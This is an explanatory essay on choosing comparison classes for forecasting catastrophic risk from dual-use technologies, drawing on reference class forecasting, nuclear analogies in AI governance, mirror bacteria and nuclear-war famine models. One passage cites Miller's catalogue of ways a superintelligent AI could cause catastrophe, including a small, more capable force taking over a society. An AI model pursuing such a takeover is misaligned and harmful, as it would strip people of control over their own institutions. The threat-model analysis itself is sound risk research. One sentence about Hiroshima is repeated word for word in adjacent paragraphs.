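# Choosing comparison classes for catastrophic risk from dual-use technologies

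## What a comparison class is and what it can show

A comparison class is a set of past cases that people use to judge a new one. In debates about technology, people usually want to judge how dangerous a new invention could be. The invention has little history of its own, so they compare it with older technologies such as nuclear weapons, pathogen research, aviation and software. Their choice can change the answer even when the invention is the same. Comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that a few people could use it to kill millions in a day. Comparison with commercial aviation suggests that it would kill at most a few hundred people at a time and become safer as engineers learn from each accident. Comparison with software suggests that it would fail constantly, but that most failures would do little damage and soon be fixed.

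Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and seriously harmful uses, whether the distinction is between civilian and military uses or between peaceful and criminal ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of an AI model with biological capabilities, which can help medical researchers but also someone developing a weapon.

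A catastrophe is harm above a stated threshold, and writers set very different thresholds. Chin counts as catastrophic any widespread harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A stricter threshold is the death of 1% of humanity within a decade, which is more than 80 million people at today's population. A historical record may contain several events above the first threshold and none above the second, so nobody can check a probability of catastrophe unless its threshold is stated.

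A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a comparison class, per unit of exposure. The unit may be a year, an invention, a facility-year (one facility operating for one year) or a whole programme, and the choice can change the forecast. Suppose 100 laboratories work for ten years and have one serious leak between them. The base rate is one leak per 1,000 facility-years, or one leak per decade. If the number of laboratories then grows to 1,000, the first rate implies a leak every year, while the second still implies one every ten years.

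Danger depends on how severe failures can be as well as how often they happen. The severity ceiling is the largest harm that one failure or one deliberate use could cause. An accidental airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the first failure, so its severity ceiling is far higher.

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while the inside view relies on the details of the case at hand. *Inside Outside View*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that people have since stretched "outside view" to cover other kinds of reasoning. The narrow meaning is the useful one because it requires the forecaster to use a record that others can count.

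### The reference class problem

The chance that a particular aircraft will crash can be estimated from the frequency of crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same model, or among the aircraft that one airline has flown in the past ten years. These frequencies differ, but all three are correct, and the aircraft belongs to all three classes. More data would make each frequency more precise but would not determine which one applies to this aircraft. Narrowing the class by model, airline, age and route makes its members more similar to the aircraft, but each added condition leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a frequency. A class that matches the aircraft in every respect contains only that aircraft and therefore no crashes.

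This is known as the reference class problem, "reference class" being the usual term in the literature for a comparison class. The logician John Venn described it in 1876, writing that "every single thing or event has an indefinite number of properties" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named the problem. Philosophers have usually treated it as a fault in the frequentist theory, which defines a probability as a frequency in some class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023),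 a reply in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argues that relabelling a probability as a degree of belief does not help, because the believer still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it. A forecaster who calls a number "only a judgement" therefore still faces the problem.

The philosopher James Franklin proposes solving this problem by grouping all cases that share every feature with which the outcome varies. House prices vary with the number of bathrooms but not with the owner's eye colour, so houses should be grouped by number of bathrooms. This works for houses because thousands of sales show which features matter. There have been too few catastrophes to show this, so the choice of class rests on arguments about causes. The criteria in "How to choose which technologies to compare" are meant to constrain those arguments.

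### Why forecasters start from base rates

Comparison classes are worth using even though every class is open to dispute, mainly because people who study only the case in front of them err in a predictable direction.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and author are singular information, and how novels generally sell is distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable, and neglect distributional information. As a result, planners underestimate how long projects take, an error the paper names the planning fallacy. For example, a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Planners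 discount each setback because it is unlikely, but if there are ten independent setbacks, each with a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one happens. A planner who looks at how long similar buildings usually take can allow for setbacks without predicting which ones will happen.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. Their procedure has five steps: choose a class, estimate the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case, judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, and then pull the estimate toward the class average accordingly:

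corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. She thinks she would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If her impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the forecast would be 4,000 for every book. The weight on inside knowledge thus depends on the forecaster's track record, and hardly anyone has a track record of predictions about a new technology.

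Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" around 1993. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor on plans and scenarios.

Kahneman's favourite illustration was a failed forecast by his own team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. A colleague with expertise in curricula then estimated from memory that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later. Writing in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in that case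 "surely a fluke". He claimed only that a properly chosen class gives a roughly correct range, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far outside it.

Public works provide better evidence. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs in the transport projects it reviewed exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Errors caused by bad data or crude models would have scattered around zero and shrunk over time. Across 70 years of records, the errors did not scatter around zero or shrink, which points to optimism or to deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved.

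His remedy, reference class forecasting, predicts a project's cost directly from the outcomes of similar past projects. For the British transport ministry, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi assembled a class of 172 completed roads, of which 80% had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32%, so a £100 million road is budgeted at £132 million. For rail, the addition is 57%. The method was first used in practice in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh that its promoter expected to cost about £320 million. Based on the rail class, the forecast was that the line needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of not overspending, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million. That is about £628 million in 2004 prices, so the forecast was right to raise the promoter's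 estimate but raised it far too little.

Britain made the method mandatory in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with 50 public projects from an earlier Treasury study. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones. Of the 39 later projects, 62% finished within budget, against an official target of 50%. Of 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method, 53% finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

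The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates what the method achieved. The two samples come from different studies, the earlier one covered public procurement in general and not just transport, and Park left out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst. Adding an allowance to a budget also makes it harder to exceed, so some of the improvement simply reflects larger budgets. The American comparison is stronger evidence because it covers the same years and measures each country against its own target. Even so, the British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the cost of any single project remained very uncertain even though the method brought the average overrun close to zero.

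Researchers still argue about why reference class forecasting works. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, found that most head-to-head comparisons favour the method. One exception came from Iceland, where forecasts were already fairly accurate. The review also reports critics who blame overruns more on complexity and honest error than on bias, and it calls the science "far from settled". Average overruns across 25 types of project range from 1% to 238%. The reference class problem arises even for roads and railways. Chapman reports that both road and rail projects in Sweden typically came in on budget, with a typical overrun of only 2.7% for roads. A Swedish planner who used the international figures would therefore budget for overruns that Sweden mostly does not have.

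### From roads to catastrophes

Roads are many and alike. Catastrophes are few and unlike, and the difference removes most of what made the method succeed.

The first thing that forecasters of catastrophes lack is regular feedback. Kahneman and Tversky noted that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically falls outside it in more than 25% of cases. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, probably because they face the same kind of problem every day and learn the result the next morning.

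A transport ministry also has a portfolio of projects. If it sets a hundred budgets from the right distribution, savings on some projects offset overspending on others, and it matters little that no single budget was right. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, argues more generally that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem, while statistical tools alone cannot solve it for an individual case. A society deciding about one new technology faces an individual case, because avoiding other catastrophes would not offset one that happened.

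Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that a suitable comparison class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky had already responded to the objection that their procedure will almost never predict an exceptional event. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by raising many false alarms, which is not worth it in most situations. This argument is convincing for book sales, but much weaker where one missed event could kill millions and a false alarm means a year's delay, because it assumes that the two errors are roughly equally bad.

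Technologies that are hard to compare by total harm can sometimes be compared by a measure of something they share. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by total cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun, because the percentage reflects how realistic the planning was, and all the projects involve planning. Similarly, reactors and pathogen laboratories are easier to compare by how many times trained staff break a containment rule per facility-year than by deaths. This rate measures something narrower, but records of it exist.

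### Three questions a comparison can serve

Much confusion about comparisons comes from using one technology to judge how likely a harm is, how large it could be, and how well people can control it. These questions need different evidence. Estimating likelihood requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, and "How to turn a comparison class into a probability" derives its estimates from these. One well-understood case may be enough to estimate size. A single nuclear explosion over a city showed what such a weapon can do, but almost nothing about how often anyone would use one. Judging control requires a history of what operators, regulators and governments tried, and whether it worked.

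A technology can therefore be a good guide to one question and a bad guide to another. Nuclear weapons help show how large a catastrophe could be, but they are a poor guide to controlling anything that people can copy for free, since a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can look for. The history of software shows how hard it is to recall a tool once copies are in circulation, but the modest damage from most past failures is a poor guide to the harm a failure could do in a program that runs a power grid. When one speaker cites Hiroshima and another cites the safety of air travel, they often aren't contradicting each other, because the first is talking about the size of a catastrophe and the second about control.

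Some comparisons are not meant to produce a number. Chin pairs each of six catastrophic AI risks with a historical precedent and sets out their similarities and differences to trace, step by step, how a hazard turns into harm. A precedent can work well for this even if it happened only once.

Likelihood and control are also hard to separate, because every base rate reflects the controls in force when the events occurred. The crash rate of modern airliners, for example, comes from certified aircraft flown by licensed pilots in an industry that investigates its accidents. Anyone who applies that rate to a new technology is assuming that it will have similar certification, licensing and accident investigation, and should check whether it will.

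## How to choose which technologies to compare

The choice of class rests on an argument about causes, and the order of that argument matters, because someone who has already seen the outcomes can usually find a reason to prefer the class that gives the answer they want. A sound order is:

1. State the outcome and its threshold.
2. Write down the causal path that would lead to it.
3. List past cases that share that path.
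4. Fix the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out.
5. Record how each comparison differs from the new technology.
6. Test whether the conclusion survives another reasonable class.

Suppose a company plans to put a million driverless cars on the road, and a city wants to know how dangerous they would be. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, but very few crashes kill more than a few dozen. The record of human-driven cars is the obvious comparison if the city is worried about total deaths. But that record is nearly useless for judging the risk of a thousand deaths in one day from one cause, because it contains millions of crashes but almost no events like that.

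Chin writes a causal path as a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is a central server that can change the software in every car, the event is a faulty or malicious update, and the consequence is that thousands of cars crash in the same hour. Human drivers don't all make the same mistake at the same moment, so the better comparisons are occasions when a company sent one update to many machines, such as phones, office computers or hospital equipment. Different parts of the path may need different comparisons. Past software updates can show how often a bad one gets through, while pile-ups in fog are better evidence of what happens when many cars lose control together.

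The inclusion rule should be precise enough that a stranger could use it to produce the same list. The city might include every update since 2010 that a company sent automatically to more than a million machines. This would include the updates that went well, which are easily forgotten. If the city collected only the famous failures, it would find a failure rate of 100%. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, applied this sort of rule to publications, so readers can see what it let in, though they may dislike the rule itself. She searched databases for set keywords and kept a work only if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history. She then dropped works that did not engage with a nuclear case or made no recommendation, which left 43.

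The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a useful way to record differences. In her 1960s book *Models and Analogies in Science*, she sorted the properties of two things into known likenesses, known differences and properties nobody has tested yet. Her example compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have a colour. Physicists learned from the comparison by asking about the properties they had not yet sorted. Hesse also required a likeness to be causally connected in some way to whatever people infer from it.

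In the city's case, the known likeness is that one server reaches every machine. A known difference is that an office computer can freeze without hurting anyone, while a car at speed cannot. This is a disanalogy, a difference that changes the conclusion, because it raises the number of deaths per failure. An untested property is whether the company could halt a bad update after the first hundred cars. People tend to count untested properties as likenesses without noticing, though they could often test them.

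A reasonable alternative class shares the causal path and is one a well-informed opponent would choose. For example, the city could use updates to aircraft and medical devices as its comparison class instead of software in general. The choice would hardly matter if the two classes gave yearly chances of a mass failure of 1 in 100 and 1 in 300, but if they gave 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, the city would have to report both and explain the gap. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) similarly collects rival reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI instead of defending one.

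### Which likenesses matter

Eight properties are usually relevant when comparing technologies for catastrophic risk, though two technologies can also resemble each other in many ways that have no bearing on it.

The worst harm that a technology's failure could cause determines how much we can learn from its ordinary failures. Most dam failures kill nobody, but one in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people. Someone who had studied a hundred ordinary dam failures would have learned little about that one.

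Self-propagation is the ability of a harm to spread without further help from whoever caused it, as infections and computer worms do. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. As long as R is below 1, one infection leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − R)

infections, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Above 1 the formula no longer applies, and the outbreak grows until immunity, intervention or a shortage of hosts stops it. Two pathogens with slightly different values of R can thus cause harms of completely different sizes. A poisonous chemical does not multiply at all, so its record is a poor guide to either.

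Reversibility matters because people usually achieve good safety records by learning from failures. Airlines, for example, can ground a type of aircraft after a crash. If the first failure is permanent, the fact that other industries improved after their failures offers little reassurance. Losses of information are often permanent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) points out that governments could not undo their failures to protect nuclear secrets.

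The cost of obtaining a technology determines how many states or groups could cause a catastrophe with it. Suppose ten states can build a weapon, and each independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.1%. If 10,000 groups could build it and each had the same independent chance, the total would be about 63%. A technology that only a few governments can afford is therefore a poor guide to one that will soon be cheap, even if the two are equally destructive.

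It is easier to keep a technology expensive when it needs physical inputs that someone can control. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on what they could monitor, such as test explosions, missiles and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb work. The American government also tried to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, but Vermeer recounts that its export controls failed to stop the software and the knowledge behind it from spreading.

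The faster a technology changes, the sooner its accident record goes out of date. Crash statistics for an airliner that has flown for twenty years still apply to the aircraft in service, but statistics for a product redesigned every year describe machines that are no longer in use. The choice of comparison can go out of date too. Hatz found that early works on AI tended to focus on the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it, while later ones focused more on treaties and inspection agencies. She suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

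Who operates the technology also matters, because an army, a listed company and a hobbyist keep different things secret, gain different things from taking risks and answer to different people. "How to compare commercial and state-run programmes" covers these differences.

Warning before harm is the time between something going wrong and people getting hurt, along with any visible signs in between. Pilots report near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but did not, so regulators can act before anyone dies. Workers who inhaled asbestos often fell ill only decades later. People's record of controlling technologies that gave plenty of warning will overstate how well they can control one that gives none.

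Of these eight properties, the one that drives the causal path to catastrophe matters more than the other seven combined, so choosing a comparison by counting matches would be a mistake.

### How researchers have chosen

Vermeer, writing for the research institute RAND, wanted to know what older technologies can teach about governing AI, so his comparisons concern control and not likelihood. He picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His main reason was that influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the way that governments or scientists had governed these technologies. He also wanted cases that differed from one another. He then compared them on four properties:

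| Property | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The surprising "no" for genetic engineering applies to the field as it was in 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for their own research. Vermeer warns that the threats have changed since then.

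His advice is conditional. Governments could borrow from nuclear governance if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware they can monitor. If the risks are minimal, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific institutions help researchers agree on rules. This is more useful than comparing AI to a single technology, because readers who disagree with him about the cost of AI can see which advice would apply.

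Vermeer's list of cases is harder to defend. He chose his four properties because each appears in at least one of his four technologies, but he should have set the criteria first and used them to choose the cases. He admits in a footnote that the properties pointing toward nuclear governance could also describe automated vehicles, which he would have included if he had fixed a selection rule in advance.

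Hatz examined only comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Critics object that the two are too different, since AI is software with countless uses, private companies build much of it, and experts disagree about its risks. But she found that much of the literature uses the comparison in ways that don't require a close likeness. Some writers borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy, such as mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. One proposal adapts this idea to rival states that could sabotage each other's AI projects. Other writers take a warning from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The episode also shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of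 a decisive technology, which widens the range of options to consider for AI.

A comparison between technologies can provide vocabulary or a warning even if it doesn't provide a base rate. The warning can even come from a difference between them. For example, people can copy software for free, which is a reason not to simply imitate nuclear inspections. People go wrong when they choose a comparison for its vocabulary and then treat it as a forecast. A diplomat can talk about deterrence between AI developers, but that gives no reason to expect them to avoid disaster because the Cold War powers did.

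"Nuclear" also covers several largely unrelated comparisons. Some works in the review are about secrecy among physicists before 1945, others about arms treaties, and others about the regulation or legal liability of power stations. An arms race and a reactor accident have almost no causal steps in common. Hatz's inclusion rule also tends to leave out people who think nuclear history has no lessons for AI, so her review is good evidence of how writers use the comparison but weak evidence of how many experts find it useful.

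*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) chooses comparisons by pattern of failure instead of by technology. It lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe, and pairs each with cases where something similar did serious harm. Miller cites Hernán Cortés in Mexico and the Norman conquest of England as cases of a small but more capable group taking over a larger society. The examples of a flawed system that is too essential to switch off include old control software in power grids and hospital record systems that doctors dislike but that billing depends on.

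Matching by pattern follows the causal path more closely than matching by type of technology. Cortés's expedition and a computer program have no parts in common, but the fear in both cases is that a small force captures a few positions from which it can direct everyone else. However, Miller looked for cases in which the pattern had caused harm, so the essay cannot show how often the weaker side held out. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, hoping to conquer it, and four of them survived. Miller also cites Napoleon, whom a large coalition eventually defeated. In a later comment, Miller agreed that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Without such defenses, the catalogue shows that each pattern is possible but gives no base rates.

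### A worked example: mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and none could evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build a mirror bacterium. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that this was probably at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should do it. The 38 authors included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group were initially sceptical about the danger.

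The worst outcome they could not rule out is lethal infection across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. For a forecast, the threshold could be the death of 1% of humanity within a decade.

The path begins when someone makes a mirror bacterium and it leaves the laboratory, by accident or on purpose. Outdoors, viruses and microscopic predators kill ordinary bacteria, but they rely on the shape of their prey's molecules to recognise or digest it, so they would probably fail against mirror bacteria. The bacterium could then enter people, animals and plants through the small breaches that bacteria pass through all the time. Immune systems also depend heavily on molecular shape, so they might respond too weakly to clear it. In both settings, the fear is that the organism would escape the controls that normally keep bacteria in check.

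Genetically modified crops are a poor comparison for mirror life, although they also come out of laboratories and biotechnology companies. People have grown them since the 1990s without a catastrophe of this size. Early enthusiasts for mirror life thought of it as a contained industrial product too. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church, who later co-wrote the warning in *Science*, and the writer Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a safe place to experiment because it would not interact with other life. But organisms that cannot interact with mirror bacteria cannot eat them either. Modified crops consist of ordinary molecules, and their good record depends on insects being able to feed on them and microbes being able to rot them.

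Invasive species such as rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes on Guam multiplied where little kept their numbers down, and the fear is that mirror bacteria would do the same outdoors. Adamala and colleagues also make this comparison. It may understate the risk, because a mirror bacterium might escape nearly all of its natural enemies, while an ordinary invader escapes only some. But it may also overstate the risk, because a mirror bacterium could not readily use many of the common nutrients that ordinary invaders live on.

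Biologists call a species invasive only after it has spread, so a class of invasive species breaks the rule against choosing cases by their outcome. The right class is all introduced species, including those that died out unnoticed. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that many arrivals of mirror bacteria in new places might fail, but expect any population that took hold to be almost impossible to remove. A laboratory leak rate that is tolerable for a pathogen that doctors can treat and contain may therefore be intolerable for an organism that nobody could remove once it was established.

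Natural pandemics spread by themselves and have killed people on the scale in question, but their mechanism differs from that of mirror bacteria. A natural pathogen has specialised tools for invading its hosts and typically gets past their defences one at a time. Many outbreaks fade as survivors become immune. Cooper and Sweere expect the specialised tools to fail in mirror form, but they think the bacterium could still kill by multiplying slowly while little removes it. Judging by past pandemics might therefore lead us to overestimate how fast mirror bacteria would pass from person to person and underestimate how long the danger would last. Past pandemics also provide little evidence about losing crops and livestock to the same organism.

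People born with immune defects are a closer comparison for what happens inside the body. Cooper and Sweere describe two such disorders, each of which disables a major part of the immune response. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% of patients or more despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either defect disables, so in that respect the comparison understates the danger. It also overstates the danger in one way, because these patients are fighting ordinary microbes that feed well in a human body. Invasive species and immune defects each share the feared mechanism in one part of the path. Pandemics share the scale and spread but not the mechanism, and genetically modified products share none of these.

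Since 2024, the dispute has mostly been about properties of mirror bacteria that nobody has tested. The most important is whether the bacteria could find enough food in the wild. According to a study reported in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, finding food may be a much greater barrier than some warnings assume. Cooper and Sweere reply in effect that many nutrients have no handedness, so the bacteria would grow more slowly but not starve. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that the coat of the anthrax bacterium contains mirror amino acids and that a vaccine has produced antibodies against that coat. Mammals are therefore not completely defenceless, though according to the article this is probably not enough to rely on. Some scientists quoted in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* doubt that anyone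 could make a mirror organism soon.

These replies are stronger arguments about the likelihood of a catastrophe than about its size. The 2026 primer does not independently support the warning, because Cooper co-wrote the *Science* article and Sweere works for a fund that the article's authors helped found.

The forecast for mirror bacteria depends on the comparison class. If we compare them with genetically modified products, we would go ahead with the usual precautions. If we compare them with pandemics, we would stockpile treatments. If we compare them with introduced species, we would expect most escapes to come to nothing, though one might be permanent. None of these classes provides a usable probability of catastrophe. The recommendation not to build mirror bacteria depends only partly on that probability, because Adamala and colleagues also argue that there is little to gain from building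 them. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror organism. If we give up so little by abstaining, even a small chance of irreversible harm is enough to justify it, and the recommendation is wrong only if the proposed mechanism of harm is wrong or the benefits turn out to be large.

Nuclear technology is a useful comparison when the question is how to control mirror bacteria, even though the biology is unrelated. Building a mirror bacterium would currently take large investments and specialised materials, so researchers have proposed restricting certain precursors and considered monitoring some purchases, much as governments monitor fissile material. Such controls work only while access remains expensive. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could lower the cost and mean that a wider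 range of people might try.

### Common errors

People tend to choose the case they can picture. The bombing of Hiroshima and films of later nuclear tests left the public with a lasting fear of nuclear technology, and people with such a vivid precedent in mind imagine a new danger arriving in the same way. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt warns that most stories are "far too specific to be probable". A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has a 17% chance of all coming true. The same warning applies to the causal path in the procedure above. Writing out a path helps a forecaster find comparable cases, but the harm could also happen in other ways, so it is more likely than that one path.

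Advocates often settle on a policy first and find the precedent afterwards. Vermeer mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. People who favour open access to AI cite the internet, and those who want a pause can cite the moratorium that genetic engineers observed in the 1970s. Any of them may be right about the policy, but a precedent picked because it fits a policy adds no evidence for it. A fair test is whether they would have accepted the same comparison if its history had counted against their policy. Vermeer's selection has the same bias, since he took his technologies from existing proposals.

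The remaining error is to rely on one case. The scholars Hatz reviews attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Cold War tension, fears about national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Each cause implies different advice for future attempts at international control. For example, governments should share more if secrecy was to blame, but sharing more would not help if the problem was sovereignty. All four causes were present in 1946, so that case alone cannot show which mattered. A second attempt at international control that lacked one of them would teach more than further study of the Baruch Plan.

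## What the nuclear record shows

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power rely on the same physics, but they belong in separate comparison classes because they do harm in different ways and on different scales. The danger from weapons is that governments use hundreds or thousands of them in a war. The danger from a power reactor is that its cooling fails, the fuel melts and radioactive material escapes. A reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its fuel contains too little easily split uranium. The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. Estimates of deaths from a large nuclear war run into the billions.

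Reactor accidents and nuclear war also differ in the evidence available. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had several serious accidents, so analysts can calculate an accident rate. For nuclear war, the evidence is limited to the bombing of two cities in 1945, a list of near misses and a set of models.

### How a nuclear war would kill people

A nuclear war could begin with a deliberate attack, a false warning or an officer acting without orders. The other side would probably fire back, and might fire early for fear of losing its missiles on the ground. The explosions would set cities on fire. If the fires were intense enough, their smoke would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out of the air, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

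In 2022, climate, crop and fishery modellers traced this path for six wars of different sizes, three of which show the range. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

| War | Warheads | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
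| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine accounts for more than 90% of the deaths in every row, so the totals depend mainly on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Lower down, rain removes soot within days or weeks. The amount that reaches the stratosphere is the biggest uncertainty in the physical part of the estimate. The US Congress ordered a review of the science, published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists know too little about what would burn in a modern city, how the fires would merge and how high the smoke would go. It also warned that past city fires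 may be poor comparisons, because building materials and fire safety standards have changed. The climate is better understood than the fires, but the committee points out that the uncertainties compound from one step to the next.

The number of warheads is also open to dispute. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000, less than half the 4,400 in the table, because the committee assumes that countries would hold back about half their stockpiles.

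*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that university researchers have mostly predicted severe cooling from the soot, while researchers at Livermore and Los Alamos, the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it. Each side has something at stake, because if burning an enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, a first strike would be self-defeating even if nobody fired back. Ross sides with the university researchers and criticises the laboratories for not working with them, but the researchers' motives are not evidence of how high smoke would rise. During forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere. That supports the mechanism, although those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table.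 A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

The death toll also depends on what survivors do. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food. If people instead shared food equally across the world, ate all the crops that now feed livestock and wasted no food at home, the same models show enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Nobody expects people to behave that well, but assumptions about behaviour account for the entire difference between no famine and 2.5 billion people without food.

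If the threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 1% of humanity, or more than 80 million people, the two larger wars exceed it through direct deaths alone. The smaller war would pass it only if famine followed, so the soot matters there. The soot also matters for judging whether a large war would kill a twentieth of humanity or most of it.

### Two wartime uses and three near misses

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and about 140,000 within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many. A single night of conventional bombing had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo that March. Someone judging nuclear weapons by their first month of use would have concluded that they were about as deadly as a very large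 air raid. The maximum harm they could cause grew later, as governments built bombs a thousand times more powerful and kept tens of thousands of them.

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Two uses in 81 years is a poor base rate, because both followed from one decision and happened three days apart, when only one country had the bomb. The outcome people now fear, nuclear use against an opponent that could reply in kind, has never happened.

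Analysts therefore turn to near misses. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each nearly 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The break-up started one bomb's arming sequence, much as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's parachute opened, and it went through most of the remaining steps and sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented it from detonating. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that this one low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

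On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew could not tell whether war had begun. According to one crew member, the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing before the submarine surfaced.

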